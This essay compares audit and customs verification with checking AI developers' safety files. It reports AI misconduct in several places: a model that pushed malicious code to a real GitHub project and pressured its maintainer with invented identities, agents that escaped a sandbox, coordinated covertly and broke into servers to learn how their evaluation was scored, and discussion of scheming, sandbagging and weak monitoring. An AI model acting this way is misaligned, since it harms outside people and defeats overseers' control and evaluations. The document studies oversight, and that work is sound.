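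Accountants also check statements about things other than past accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions. The IAASB's standard for this work, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, could in principle cover a claim in an AI safety file. It provides for two levels of assurance.

A checker giving reasonable assurance must do enough work to state positively that the information complies with the agreed criteria in all material respects. This is a high level of assurance, though not a guarantee. The checker must assess where the information could be wrong and examine the company's controls over preparing it, which requires more than asking staff about them. If the checker intends to rely on a control, it must test whether that control works.

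For limited assurance, the checker does less work and concludes only that nothing has come to its attention to make it believe the information is materially misstated. It must warn readers in its report that this is substantially less assurance than reasonable assurance. The checker still has to identify where errors are likely and look there.

Under paragraph 49L, a checker doing limited work must do further work if it learns of a matter that causes it to believe the information "may be materially misstated". It must then gather evidence until it can conclude either that the matter is unlikely to cause a material misstatement or that it does cause one.

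Suppose a developer reports that its model succeeded in 12 of 200 attempts at planning a dangerous experiment, a rate of 6%. Its framework requires stronger safeguards at 10%. An evaluator giving limited assurance on the reported rate reads a sample of the logs and notices that the run numbers go up to 240, so 40 runs are missing from the report without explanation. If 12 of those runs succeeded, the true rate would be 24 out of 240, or 10%. The evaluator has no proof of this and may think it unlikely. But the missing runs could change whether the developer needs stronger safeguards, so the evaluator should conclude that the rate may be materially misstated and must ask for the other logs.

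If the logs show that 38 of the missing runs crashed before the model answered and the other two failed, the success rate is still only 5% or 6%, depending on whether crashes count, and the evaluator can stop there. If 15 of the missing runs succeeded, the rate is 27 out of 240, or just over 11%, and the reported figure is materially wrong. If only five runs had been missing, they could not have taken the rate past 10%, because even five successes would have brought it to only about 8%. The evaluator might still ask why the report omitted them.

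If a developer refuses to hand over the logs and the checker cannot get enough evidence without them, the checker must qualify its conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. Normally, it also must not accept a job if it believes the client's restrictions will prevent it from reaching a conclusion. A developer that wanted assurance under this standard would therefore have to agree on access to the logs before signing the contract.

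Even so, the duty in paragraph 49L depends on what the checker happens to notice. An evaluator who had read only the summary would not have seen the run numbers. Reasonable assurance would have required the evaluator to examine how the developer records and counts its runs, which would have given the evaluator a better chance of finding the gap without an initial clue.

### When certified figures stop being enough

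People who rely on a company's accounts often have an auditor's signed opinion and do not want to repeat the audit. After the telephone company WorldCom collapsed, an American court considered how far such an opinion excuses them from checking the accounts themselves. In 2000 and 2001, a group of banks had sold investors about $17 billion of WorldCom's bonds. Arthur Andersen had audited the company's annual accounts. In June 2002, WorldCom admitted that it had recorded billions of dollars of line costs, the fees it paid to use other companies' networks, as investments instead of expenses. This had inflated its profits, and investors sued the banks.

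Under the Securities Act of 1933, banks that sell new bonds are liable for material falsehoods in the offering documents unless they show that they took enough care. For most of the contents, this requires a reasonable investigation. For figures certified by an expert such as an auditor, the banks need only show that they believed the figures and had no reasonable ground to think them false.

In December 2004, Judge Denise Cote refused the banks' request to rule before trial that they had been entitled to rely on Andersen. She held that relying on an audit stops being reasonable when there are red flags, meaning information that would strip a bank of its confidence in the audited figures. One possible red flag was that WorldCom reported spending a markedly smaller share of its revenue on line costs than its competitors AT&T and Sprint. She left a jury to decide whether this should have prompted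 the banks to investigate. She also held that the banks could not treat WorldCom's unaudited quarterly figures as certified merely because Andersen had written the banks "comfort letters" describing its limited checks. The banks settled before a verdict, so no jury decided whether the line costs had been a red flag.

A fact can be a red flag without proving fraud or even making it likely. WorldCom's odd ratio was a reason to ask questions, though it might have had an innocent explanation, such as cheaper contracts or a more efficient network. The WorldCom ruling went further than the Kingston decision, in which the court excused the auditors for not comparing figures in the client's own books. However, the two cases applied different law, since a statute required the banks in WorldCom to prove their own care.

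A regulator relying on an outside evaluator's report could face a similar problem. If a model matched its rivals at ordinary programming but scored far below them at hacking, the regulator could not tell from the evaluator's signature whether the developer had removed hacking material from the model's training or the evaluator had tested the model badly.

### What an officer's signature adds

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a month after WorldCom's admission. The Act set up a public regulator for the auditors of listed companies and required each company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its annual and quarterly reports. They must certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, that they have evaluated the company's controls, and that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any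 fraud involving management. An officer who knowingly makes a false certification can face a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and twenty years if the act was wilful.

These penalties give executives a personal reason to question their staff before signing. Many companies ask division heads to sign similar statements to their superiors, so that the top executives can rely on them. But the certificate covers only what the officer knows. Executives at HealthSouth, a hospital company, certified false accounts under the new law during a fraud of about $2.7 billion. One former finance chief pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification. The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, argued that subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

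Auditors treat a signature as one piece of evidence among several because the signer may be committing fraud, as was the man who signed the stock certificate at the Kingston mill. ISAE 3000 requires a checker to ask the client for a written statement that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of, and to compare material statements of this kind with the other evidence.

An executive can also sign a false certificate in good faith. If an Anthropic executive had needed to certify that the biological-weapon filters covered all traffic, that person might have ordered a check of the records and discovered the eleven-month gap. An executive who instead trusted the engineers' description would have signed a false statement. A checker could not have told from the certificate alone whether the executive had ordered a check.

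### What audit offers a checker of AI models

Accountants share rules for measuring profit, and those rules made WorldCom's line costs expenses, so investigators could say that its accounts were wrong and by how much. AI developers have few shared rules for testing models. For example, no accepted standard sets how many tokens Mythos 5.1 should get in its RNA test. A checker can call the test weak, but would struggle to call the reported score a misstatement.

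ISAE 3000 requires a checker to make sure, before accepting the work, that the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A developer's bare claim that a model is "safe" would fail this test. The developer's own framework might supply more precise criteria, but they may not be neutral because the developer wrote them.

A developer's records are also harder to confirm with third parties. A bank keeps its own record of a customer's balance, and the auditor can ask for it. Usually nobody outside a developer has a separate record of how often a model gave dangerous answers in an internal test. A checker could still confirm some surrounding facts. The biologists who took part in the test could say how long they worked and whether the report left any of them out, and a cloud company might confirm how much computing power the developer used.

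AI checkers can repeat a test, which gives them an advantage over auditors, who cannot rerun a company's financial year. Results vary somewhat from run to run, but a large gap between the new score and the published one would need explaining.

Auditors' practice of attending a stock-taking would also work well for AI tests. The developer's staff could run a test while an evaluator watched, picked some of the prompts and checked that every run went into the results. The evaluator would need no prior suspicion, and the developer would not have to open all its records. For past tests, however, a checker depends on what the developer recorded at the time. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that without such records and truly independent verification, oversight under the proposed FRONTIER Act would begin too late.

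## Customs: doubting a declaration and asking for proof

An importer must tell customs what its goods are worth, and customs usually charges duty as a percentage of that value. When the heaters arrive, the British retailer declares their $500,000 price and supports it with the factory's invoice, which its bank has already examined. If the duty were 3%, the retailer would owe $15,000. A false invoice for $200,000 would reduce that to $6,000, so a dishonest importer has a reason to obtain one.

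Customs officers cannot check every declaration. About 4.6 billion parcels worth €150 or less entered the EU in 2024. Spending five minutes on each would take more than 200,000 full-time staff, not counting those needed to check shipping containers. An officer who opens a shipment can count the heaters and plug one in, but can verify their declared value only from contracts, bank transfers and accounts that show what the retailer paid. Customs therefore accepts most declarations unchecked, and needs a way to obtain the importer's records when something looks wrong.

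### From a doubt to a decision

The international rules are in the World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on Implementation of Article VII*, usually called the Customs Valuation Agreement. It normally sets the customs value at the price the buyer actually paid, with some adjustments. Article 17 preserves the right of customs to satisfy itself that any statement or document about value is true, and an annex adds that customs may expect importers' full cooperation, subject to national law. Neither provision requires customs to have a suspicion before it asks for proof.

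Article 17 does not explain how customs may reject a price. Developing countries, many of which depend on import duties for revenue, feared that they would be unable to act against false low prices. To win them over, negotiators added a decision known as "Shifting the Burden of Proof", according to Morgero and da Silva (2025), in *Contemporary Application of Article 17 of the Customs Valuation Agreement*. The WTO's *Decision Regarding Cases Where Customs Administrations Have Reasons to Doubt the Truth* sets out this procedure:

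1. Customs has "reason to doubt" the truth or accuracy of the declaration or its supporting documents.

2. It may ask the importer for an explanation, including documents or other evidence that the declared value is the full amount paid or payable.

3. It considers the reply, or the lack of one. If it "still has reasonable doubts", it may treat the declared price as unusable.

4. Before making a final decision, it must tell the importer its grounds, in writing if the importer asks, and allow a reasonable opportunity to respond.

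5. It must give the importer its decision and the reasons in writing.

The decision does not define "reason to doubt". Customs specialists from seven Latin American countries told Morgero and da Silva that their usual reasons for looking into a value include low prices, sales between related companies, false invoices and missing costs such as royalties.

An importer who loses can appeal to a court without penalty. If the dispute delays the final valuation, the importer can still take the goods away, though customs may require a deposit or other guarantee for the duty.

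Customs must also have real grounds for doubting a declared price. The Philippines successfully challenged Thailand at the WTO over how Thai customs treated sales between related companies. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023), the WTO panel held that customs could examine such sales but had to tell the importer why it was rejecting the price and give the importer a chance to respond. Thai customs had written that nobody could prove whether the relationship had affected the price. That was not an adequate reason, according to the law professor Ibáñez Marsilla's slides, *EURO 2004 (case C-291/15, of 16 June 2016)*.

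### A genuine invoice at half the usual price

In March 2014 a Hungarian company called EURO 2004 imported a 13-tonne consignment from China and declared a value of about €8,288. Customs released the goods after a partial inspection and later checked the documents. The invoice matched the company's accounts, its proofs of payment and a bank certificate. But the price per kilo of the cotton oven gloves and microfibre floor cloths was exceptionally low compared with the statistical average for such goods, and for some of them it was more than 50% below that average.

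Customs asked the company to prove the value. The company replied that it had paid its Chinese partner the invoiced sum, but sent no new evidence. Customs then rejected that price, used the price of similar goods and raised the total value to about €9,676. The company owed another €41 in duty and €153 in value added tax. It went to court, arguing that it had got a low price through good business relations.

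In its *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 16 June 2016* (2016), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, found nothing in EU law to prevent this practice. A gap of that size appeared to be enough to justify both the doubt and the rejection, even though customs had not questioned the invoice's authenticity. The Hungarian court still had to decide whether the doubts were valid and whether the company had had a fair chance to answer them.

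Customs began with only a price comparison, which could not show what EURO 2004 had paid. That was enough to shift the burden of producing evidence to the importer, which is reasonable because the importer has the contract and the correspondence. EURO 2004 might have met the burden with a price list offering other buyers the same discount, or with emails about surplus stock. Customs relied on the same price gap to question the declaration and to reject it, and the only new fact in between was the company's failure to explain the gap. The threshold for rejection is therefore higher mainly because the importer has had a chance to remove the doubt, and customs does not need stronger evidence of its own.

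This can be hard on an honest importer, who may struggle to prove it made no secret extra payment. Ibáñez Marsilla asked whether the declared price now applies only where the authorities are happy to apply it. Some EU countries also ask for proof without showing the importer any of the data behind their doubts, according to minutes of an expert group published by the European Commission (2025). An importer cannot easily explain a price gap without knowing what customs compared its price with, so the later duty to give grounds is important.

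EU judges have limited the use of averages. To detect undervalued textiles and footwear, EU officials calculated a "lowest acceptable price" at half the EU average and used it as a risk threshold, according to a judgment reproduced by Lexploria. In the *Keladis* cases, Greek customs used such a figure to value Turkish textiles that it could no longer inspect and that the invoices described only vaguely. In January 2026 the Court of Justice allowed this only as a last resort, Baker McKenzie (2026) explains. Customs must say why it could not use the better methods, set out the data behind its figure and let the importer defend the declared price. It need not disclose confidential information from anti-fraud databases, since smugglers could use it to avoid detection.

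Customs can also ask too few questions. The EU's anti-fraud office warned member states that Chinese textiles and footwear were being extremely undervalued and asked them to make appropriate checks, according to a case summary from the law publisher ICLR. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the United Kingdom had broken EU law by failing to apply effective controls.

### Certificates of origin

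Importers often pay less duty on goods from a country that has a trade agreement with their own. They prove the origin with a certificate or an exporter's statement, but a customs officer can't tell by looking at a shirt, for example, whether the document is correct.

The EU and many of its neighbours use the Regional Convention on pan-Euro-Mediterranean preferential rules of origin. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Eighth Chamber) of 27 March 2025* (2025) concerned article 32 of the convention's original rules, which some members began to replace that year. Under article 32, customs in the importing country may have a proof of origin verified if they have reasonable doubts about the document, the origin of the goods or another requirement. They may also select documents for verification at random.

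In either situation the importing country sends the papers back to customs in the exporting country, which can demand evidence and inspect the exporter's accounts. The importing country may suspend the lower duty in the meantime, but must offer to release the goods, subject to precautions such as a deposit. If it had reasonable doubts and gets no reply within ten months, or a reply that does not settle the matter, it must normally refuse the lower duty.

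The ten-month rule does not cover random checks. This is fair, because nobody is under suspicion in a random check and a foreign customs office may be to blame for the lack of a reply. That office may also be checking a certificate it issued itself.

### Audits after release and trusted traders

EURO 2004's goods had already left customs when officers questioned the price. EU law let officers inspect business documents after release to check that a declaration was accurate, at the premises of the importer or anyone else involved in the trade. This access was routine, since officers did not need to doubt the declaration first.

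Brian O'Shea, a customs lawyer whom Morgero and da Silva interviewed, considered such audits the most effective way to apply the valuation rules. Officers rarely have time to trace payments while goods wait at the port, and fraudsters usually present papers that look consistent. In Uruguay, valuation specialists can audit an import up to five years after release. But audits work badly where importers keep poor accounts, have no fixed address and often change their business names, as many do in developing countries.

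The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, contained in the UK government's *Protocol Amending the Marrakesh Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (2019), requires members to carry out audits after releasing goods and allows them to select consignments at random. Members must offer simpler procedures to authorised operators, traders that meet set criteria. The criteria may include a good compliance record, proper record-keeping and financial solvency.

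The European Parliament approved a stronger version of this status on 16 September 2026. "Trust and Check" traders will have to undergo an audit and give customs access to their electronic systems, Eunews (2026) reports. In return, customs will check their consignments less often, but can revoke the status if they break the rules. EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, says the most reliable companies will be able to release goods without active customs intervention. Most of the wider reform starts to apply 12 months after it enters into force, according to Mondaq's *The EU’s Largest Customs Overhaul in Decades is Almost Final* (2026).

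These traders give customs more information than other importers do. Customs can read their records, so it doesn't need to stop as many of their lorries. An AI developer could make a similar agreement, letting an embedded evaluator read its test logs all year in exchange for a quicker review at each release.

A good record means less in AI, however. A trader may import the same gloves hundreds of times, while a developer releases only a few frontier models a year, and each may be able to do things earlier ones could not. A developer's good record could justify lighter checks on its record-keeping, but it is poor evidence that a new model is safe.

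### Using the procedure for AI files

Suppose a developer reports that its model failed a biology test, and the checker notices that the developer ended every attempt after 20 minutes although its framework allows two hours. Under the customs procedure, this would be enough for the checker to question the developer. The checker would not need to show that the developer had acted dishonestly, unlike a buyer who wants to stop payment under a letter of credit and must show that the seller did.

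The developer could remove the doubt by producing logs showing that the model gave a final wrong answer within ten minutes each time. If it only repeated the reported score, as the company EURO 2004 pointed back to its invoice, the checker could then state its grounds, wait for a reply and reject the claim in a written decision.

Rejecting the claim would not prove that the model can help someone make a weapon. Similarly, the Indian customs rule in Indian Kanoon's *Section 12(2) in The Customs Valuation (Determination of Value of Imported Goods)* (2007) is explicit that it provides a way to reject a declared value but not to determine the right one. Customs then determines the value by trying methods in a fixed order, starting with the price of identical goods and then of similar goods. An AI rule would also need a fallback, such as requiring the developer to apply the safeguards for the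 next level of capability until it produces better evidence.

The customs guarantee is harder to copy. An importer can collect disputed goods because customs risks losing only money, which a deposit can cover. No deposit would make up for a catastrophe, so a developer releasing a model during a dispute might have to limit who could use it or block more of its answers.

Random checks would have to run alongside this procedure. A developer that knows what makes checkers suspicious can write a file that raises no questions, much as the fraudsters O'Shea describes prepare consistent papers. If the checker picks some tests at random and asks for their logs, the developer cannot predict which results it will have to support. Because the selection is random, the developer also has no reason to take the request as an accusation.

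### Too few models to compare

The Hungarian officers could doubt the price of oven gloves because they had statistics on what other importers paid. Customs can often compare a price with thousands of similar transactions, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they do not all run the same tests. If one developer reports a 6% success rate in biology and another reports 20%, the gap may be due to the questions or the time allowed, so a checker has no meaningful average to use.

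Customs sometimes lacks comparable goods too. A Bulgarian importer, Lidikar, declared a car from Canada at 3,310 Canadian dollars, but Canadian customs had recorded the same car's export at 15,889. Because the car was damaged, Bulgarian customs could not value it by comparing it with other cars, so it used the Canadian figure. In March 2026 the EU's General Court accepted that customs may use such a figure as a last resort, VATupdate reports, though the Bulgarian court had to verify that it matched the car's actual value.

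An AI checker would similarly do better with a second source of evidence on the same model, which it can get by repeating the test, than with an average across companies. It could also compare the model with the developer's previous one on the same test, and ask for an explanation if the newer and generally more capable model did much worse.

Comparisons can also mislead if nobody has verified the figures. Morgero and da Silva found that customs databases in Guatemala, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay include the declared values of goods that passed through automatic clearance. If most importers of a product understate its price, a false invoice looks normal. Similarly, if several AI developers give their models too little time on a test, a checker who compares their published scores will see nothing odd. The checker would need scores that an outsider had verified. Even METR's exercise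 with four companies covered far too few models for the kind of statistics customs officers use.

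## Facts that give reason to look beyond an AI safety file

An AI checker does not have the price averages that customs officers use, so it has to base its doubts on other facts. Seven kinds of fact can give it reason to look beyond the file. It can find three of them by reading the file: a gap or contradiction, a conclusion that the evidence does not support, and heavy redaction, which has much the same effect as a refusal to answer. The other four usually come from outside the file: a change to the model, a conflicting outside test, an incident, and a report from an insider.

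Like red flags in securities law, these facts are only reasons to ask questions, and each can have an innocent explanation. The sensible first step is the least intrusive one that could show whether the explanation is innocent or worrying.

### Gaps and contradictions

Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of that case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the case separately and noted their concerns. Then they checked its logic, worked out ways the model could cause harm, searched for counterexamples and wrote three arguments against the case. DeepMind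 clarified its main claim before the review began and was able to comment on a draft, but the reviewers had little other contact with the company.

The reviewers found large gaps in DeepMind's safety case. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They could not tell whether the "model" was the language model alone or included its tools, memory and guardrails. The case covered "internal deployment", but DeepMind did not specify which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use the model or who would oversee its work.

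The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. If it was only research, many of the gaps have an innocent explanation, since a research paper doesn't need to list every team that might use a model. DeepMind may also have the missing documents but not have published them. A gap therefore justifies little more than a written question until the developer has answered. Barrett and colleagues thought that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material, instead of spending time reconstructing it.

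Contradictions can have equally innocent explanations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving than they used to. The estimate was about 1.7 times the earlier pace in one system card, and later rose to about 1.9 times because it included newer internal models. A checker who saw only the two figures would be right to ask about them, and Anthropic could explain the difference in a sentence.

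### Conclusions that the evidence does not support

DeepMind claimed that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. It then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

The first part depended on the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues found little evidence for this in the safety case and offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in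 45 minutes. The Knight Capital example is weak because the loss falls well short of the $1 billion in the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. Both events were accidents, but the CrowdStrike case shows that one bad change can do enormous damage if it gets through ordinary controls. A saboteur with the right access might therefore not need to hide for long.

On the second part, the reviewers thought the results moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities in DeepMind's tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

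DeepMind had released its tests, so a checker with access to the model could repeat them. Repeating them would confirm the scores but would not show whether the tests resemble the work the model does inside Google. To learn that, the checker would need records of how staff use the model and who reviews its output. A checker who doubts one step of an argument should first ask for the evidence behind that step.

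The review has its own limits. Barrett and colleagues held what may have been a research paper to the standards for a high-stakes deployment. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias toward finding it safe. This approach helps find faults but is a poor way to estimate how much they matter, and the reviewers gave no probability that DeepMind's conclusion was wrong. They described the gaps as typical of the field.

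### Redactions and refusals

A developer can have good reasons for hiding part of a file, since a detailed account of a safeguard could help someone get around it and test results may contain trade secrets. In his audit framework, Samadi gives little or no credit for evidence that a document does not report, but partial credit for redacted evidence if the developer explains what is missing and why. That seems right, because a checker then knows what to ask for. Barrett and colleagues similarly want developers to state that restricted evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

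A natural first step is to let such a reviewer read the unredacted text, which takes the developer little effort because the text already exists. METR has reviewed unredacted text several times. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic gave it a version that included five passages missing from the public one.

The practice mattered more with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the risk that a model would act on aims its developers did not intend in a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, but they thought this was mainly because the models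 were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public who read the redacted report carefully would have had too much confidence in the monitoring. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since showing what monitoring misses could help someone evade it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented.

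METR had much more access for a second review. From August to October 2026, its staff used internal data and interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

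The public could not check much of the evidence for this work. According to a German translation of METR's text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic redacted many of the findings METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal, but it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where they are relying on METR.

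Mowshowitz was not very surprised by METR's finding that progress had sped up. Six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already given an estimate of at least a 1.5-times speed-up. He says METR's team had expected less. Their final estimate was about twice the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3. A careful reader of the public files could therefore have got the direction right. With deeper access, METR could also look for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration, and it reported seeing none.

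An outright refusal is harder to interpret. A congressman complained that Anthropic had not released logs of its cybersecurity incidents. The company might have been protecting the victims or avoiding embarrassment. A checker can test this by narrowing the request, such as by offering to read the logs in the company's office with the victims' names removed. If the developer still refuses without giving a reason, the innocent explanations become less likely.

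### Files that no longer fit the model

If a model is safe mainly because it is not very capable, its safety file may stop being reliable once the developer builds a more capable one. METR's November review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, almost four months earlier, and Anthropic had since published the system card for Opus 5.5. If capabilities are now advancing twice as fast as before, a four-month-old file is about as far behind as an eight-month-old one used to be.

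The tests can also become outdated. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to measure further improvement. A developer could rerun such a test on a much stronger model and get almost the same score.

Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds so that if a model stays below them, the company can assume that any model it develops before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level. Barrett and colleagues objected that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities on which the safety case depends, such as situational awareness, which makes a product more useful. They wanted the case to specify what behaviour would make it invalid. Anthropic had done something related in its 2025 pilot report on sabotage, arguing that its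 conclusion also held for future models within a stated scope, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records. A checker can use limits like these to tell when a file needs another look.

A new version of a model may differ only slightly from the one the safety file covers, or the developer may have repeated the important tests without publishing the results. The checker should therefore first ask what has changed and which tests the developer has rerun. If the developer has not rerun the important ones, the checker should run them on the new model. The checker can do this without suspecting the developer, because the old file may have been accurate when the developer wrote it.

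### Conflicting results from outside tests

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking abilities by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one run, the model submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the attack failed.

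AISI published its findings on 4 August. Ten days later, Anthropic released a risk report claiming that the expected harm from known misalignment was low. This claim does not strictly contradict AISI's findings, since Anthropic was assessing the risk of catastrophe and also relied on safeguards to reduce it. But a reader who learned of the test would reasonably want to know how Anthropic had taken such behaviour into account.

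The test conditions could provide an innocent explanation for the model's behaviour. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, a practice it has since dropped, and had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The model might also have believed that everything it met was part of the simulation, and its reasoning often treated real targets as simulated. But AISI found that the model continued even after being told that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, and that it often acknowledged the possible harm.

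Anthropic then replayed the GitHub run from a point shortly before the attack. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Because the replays started so close to the attack, the 83% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves. The better figure for whole runs of this test is 9 out of 43, or about 21%. Still, the other models faced the same situation and mostly did not attack, which suggests that the test conditions were not solely to blame. AISI also saw other models carry out similar attacks in simulations.

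A good way to handle a conflict between tests is for the tester and the developer to share the relevant transcripts and each try to reproduce the behaviour. This takes time. Anthropic and AISI published their analyses on 23 October, eleven weeks after AISI's first report.

### Incidents

Also in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that can work on a task for a long time without human direction, escaped from a test environment. The swarm used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find information it needed for a task, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

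OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records of the break-in. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that they had access to its offices for six days. In its August report, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

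A safety file written before July could not have contained any of this. At most, OpenAI could have described how it isolated its agents, whether they could send each other messages and who would notice if they did. These are reasonable things to include, and Anthropic's August risk report has sections on how it isolates and monitors models during training and testing. But a developer that wrongly believes its agents are isolated will describe the isolation the same way as one whose agents really are.

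A good reader might still have asked how OpenAI had tested its isolation. The question would have been reasonable, because METR (2026) had already charted incidents of agents overstepping their instructions in its June progress report, and listed breaking out of test environments as an example of such behaviour. But a reliable answer would have required someone to try to break the isolation or search the agents' logs for messages.

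An incident shows that at least one safeguard has failed, though the cause may be a simple mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, all built by one evaluation partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

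A mistake of this kind justifies going straight to the logs and interviewing the people who ran the test, because the checker already knows that something went wrong. It does not mean that the developer lied in its file. The checker should also be able to ask about similar events. By early October OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised access incidents linked to its systems, so an inquiry confined to Hugging Face would have missed most of the incidents.

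### Reports from insiders

Employees know about discarded test runs, ignored warnings and arguments over wording that do not appear in the published file. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in autumn 2026. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz quotes his view that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". A checker should take this seriously, given Robinson's job, but a general complaint about culture does not identify a false statement. The natural response is to interview him confidentially about which tests or passages worried him, then request the records of them.

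Insiders can be wrong, some have a grudge, and they may know only some of the facts. They can help a checker only if they feel able to talk to one, and a dispute at OpenAI has made some people doubt that insiders can.

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information, including in work that involved an outside evaluator, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

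Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company had told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. He said nobody had explained what he had done wrong, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed OpenAI had really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

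In an open letter on 8 October, the three fired OpenAI safety researchers wrote that they had coordinated their outside communications with board members and senior executives. They also denied being the source of a press leak. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their fear that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak".

OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but did not describe the breach, explaining that it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said that it agreed with the letter on preserving the ability to monitor models and remained committed to outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing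 three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes the statement at length. Korbak had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but in mid-November the company announced agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who has mishandled secrets, even if that person works on safety. But the effect on a system of triggers may be much the same whoever is right. If employees don't know what they may tell an evaluator, the cautious ones will tell it nothing. If the checker then receives no reports, it can't know whether nothing is wrong or people are afraid. A written rule on what staff may share with a named checker would help both OpenAI and its employees, since either could use it to show whether a disclosure was allowed.

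### When the grounds for looking lie beyond the file

A threshold for looking beyond a safety file can be circular, like the rule in the Kingston Cotton Mill case, because meeting it may require evidence that only the developer has. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapon filters is a hard case because Anthropic had not noticed it, so the company could not have disclosed it in the file and its staff could not have reported it. An outside tester without a contractor's account would have found the filters working normally. None of the seven triggers would likely have revealed the gap.

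Evidence from outside the company can sometimes give a checker reason to look beyond the file. AISI learned about Mythos 5's behaviour from its own test, without relying on Anthropic's records. The victim of a break-in may notice it, and a former employee may come forward. But such evidence often arrives after the harm has started, and it is least likely for models the company uses only internally.

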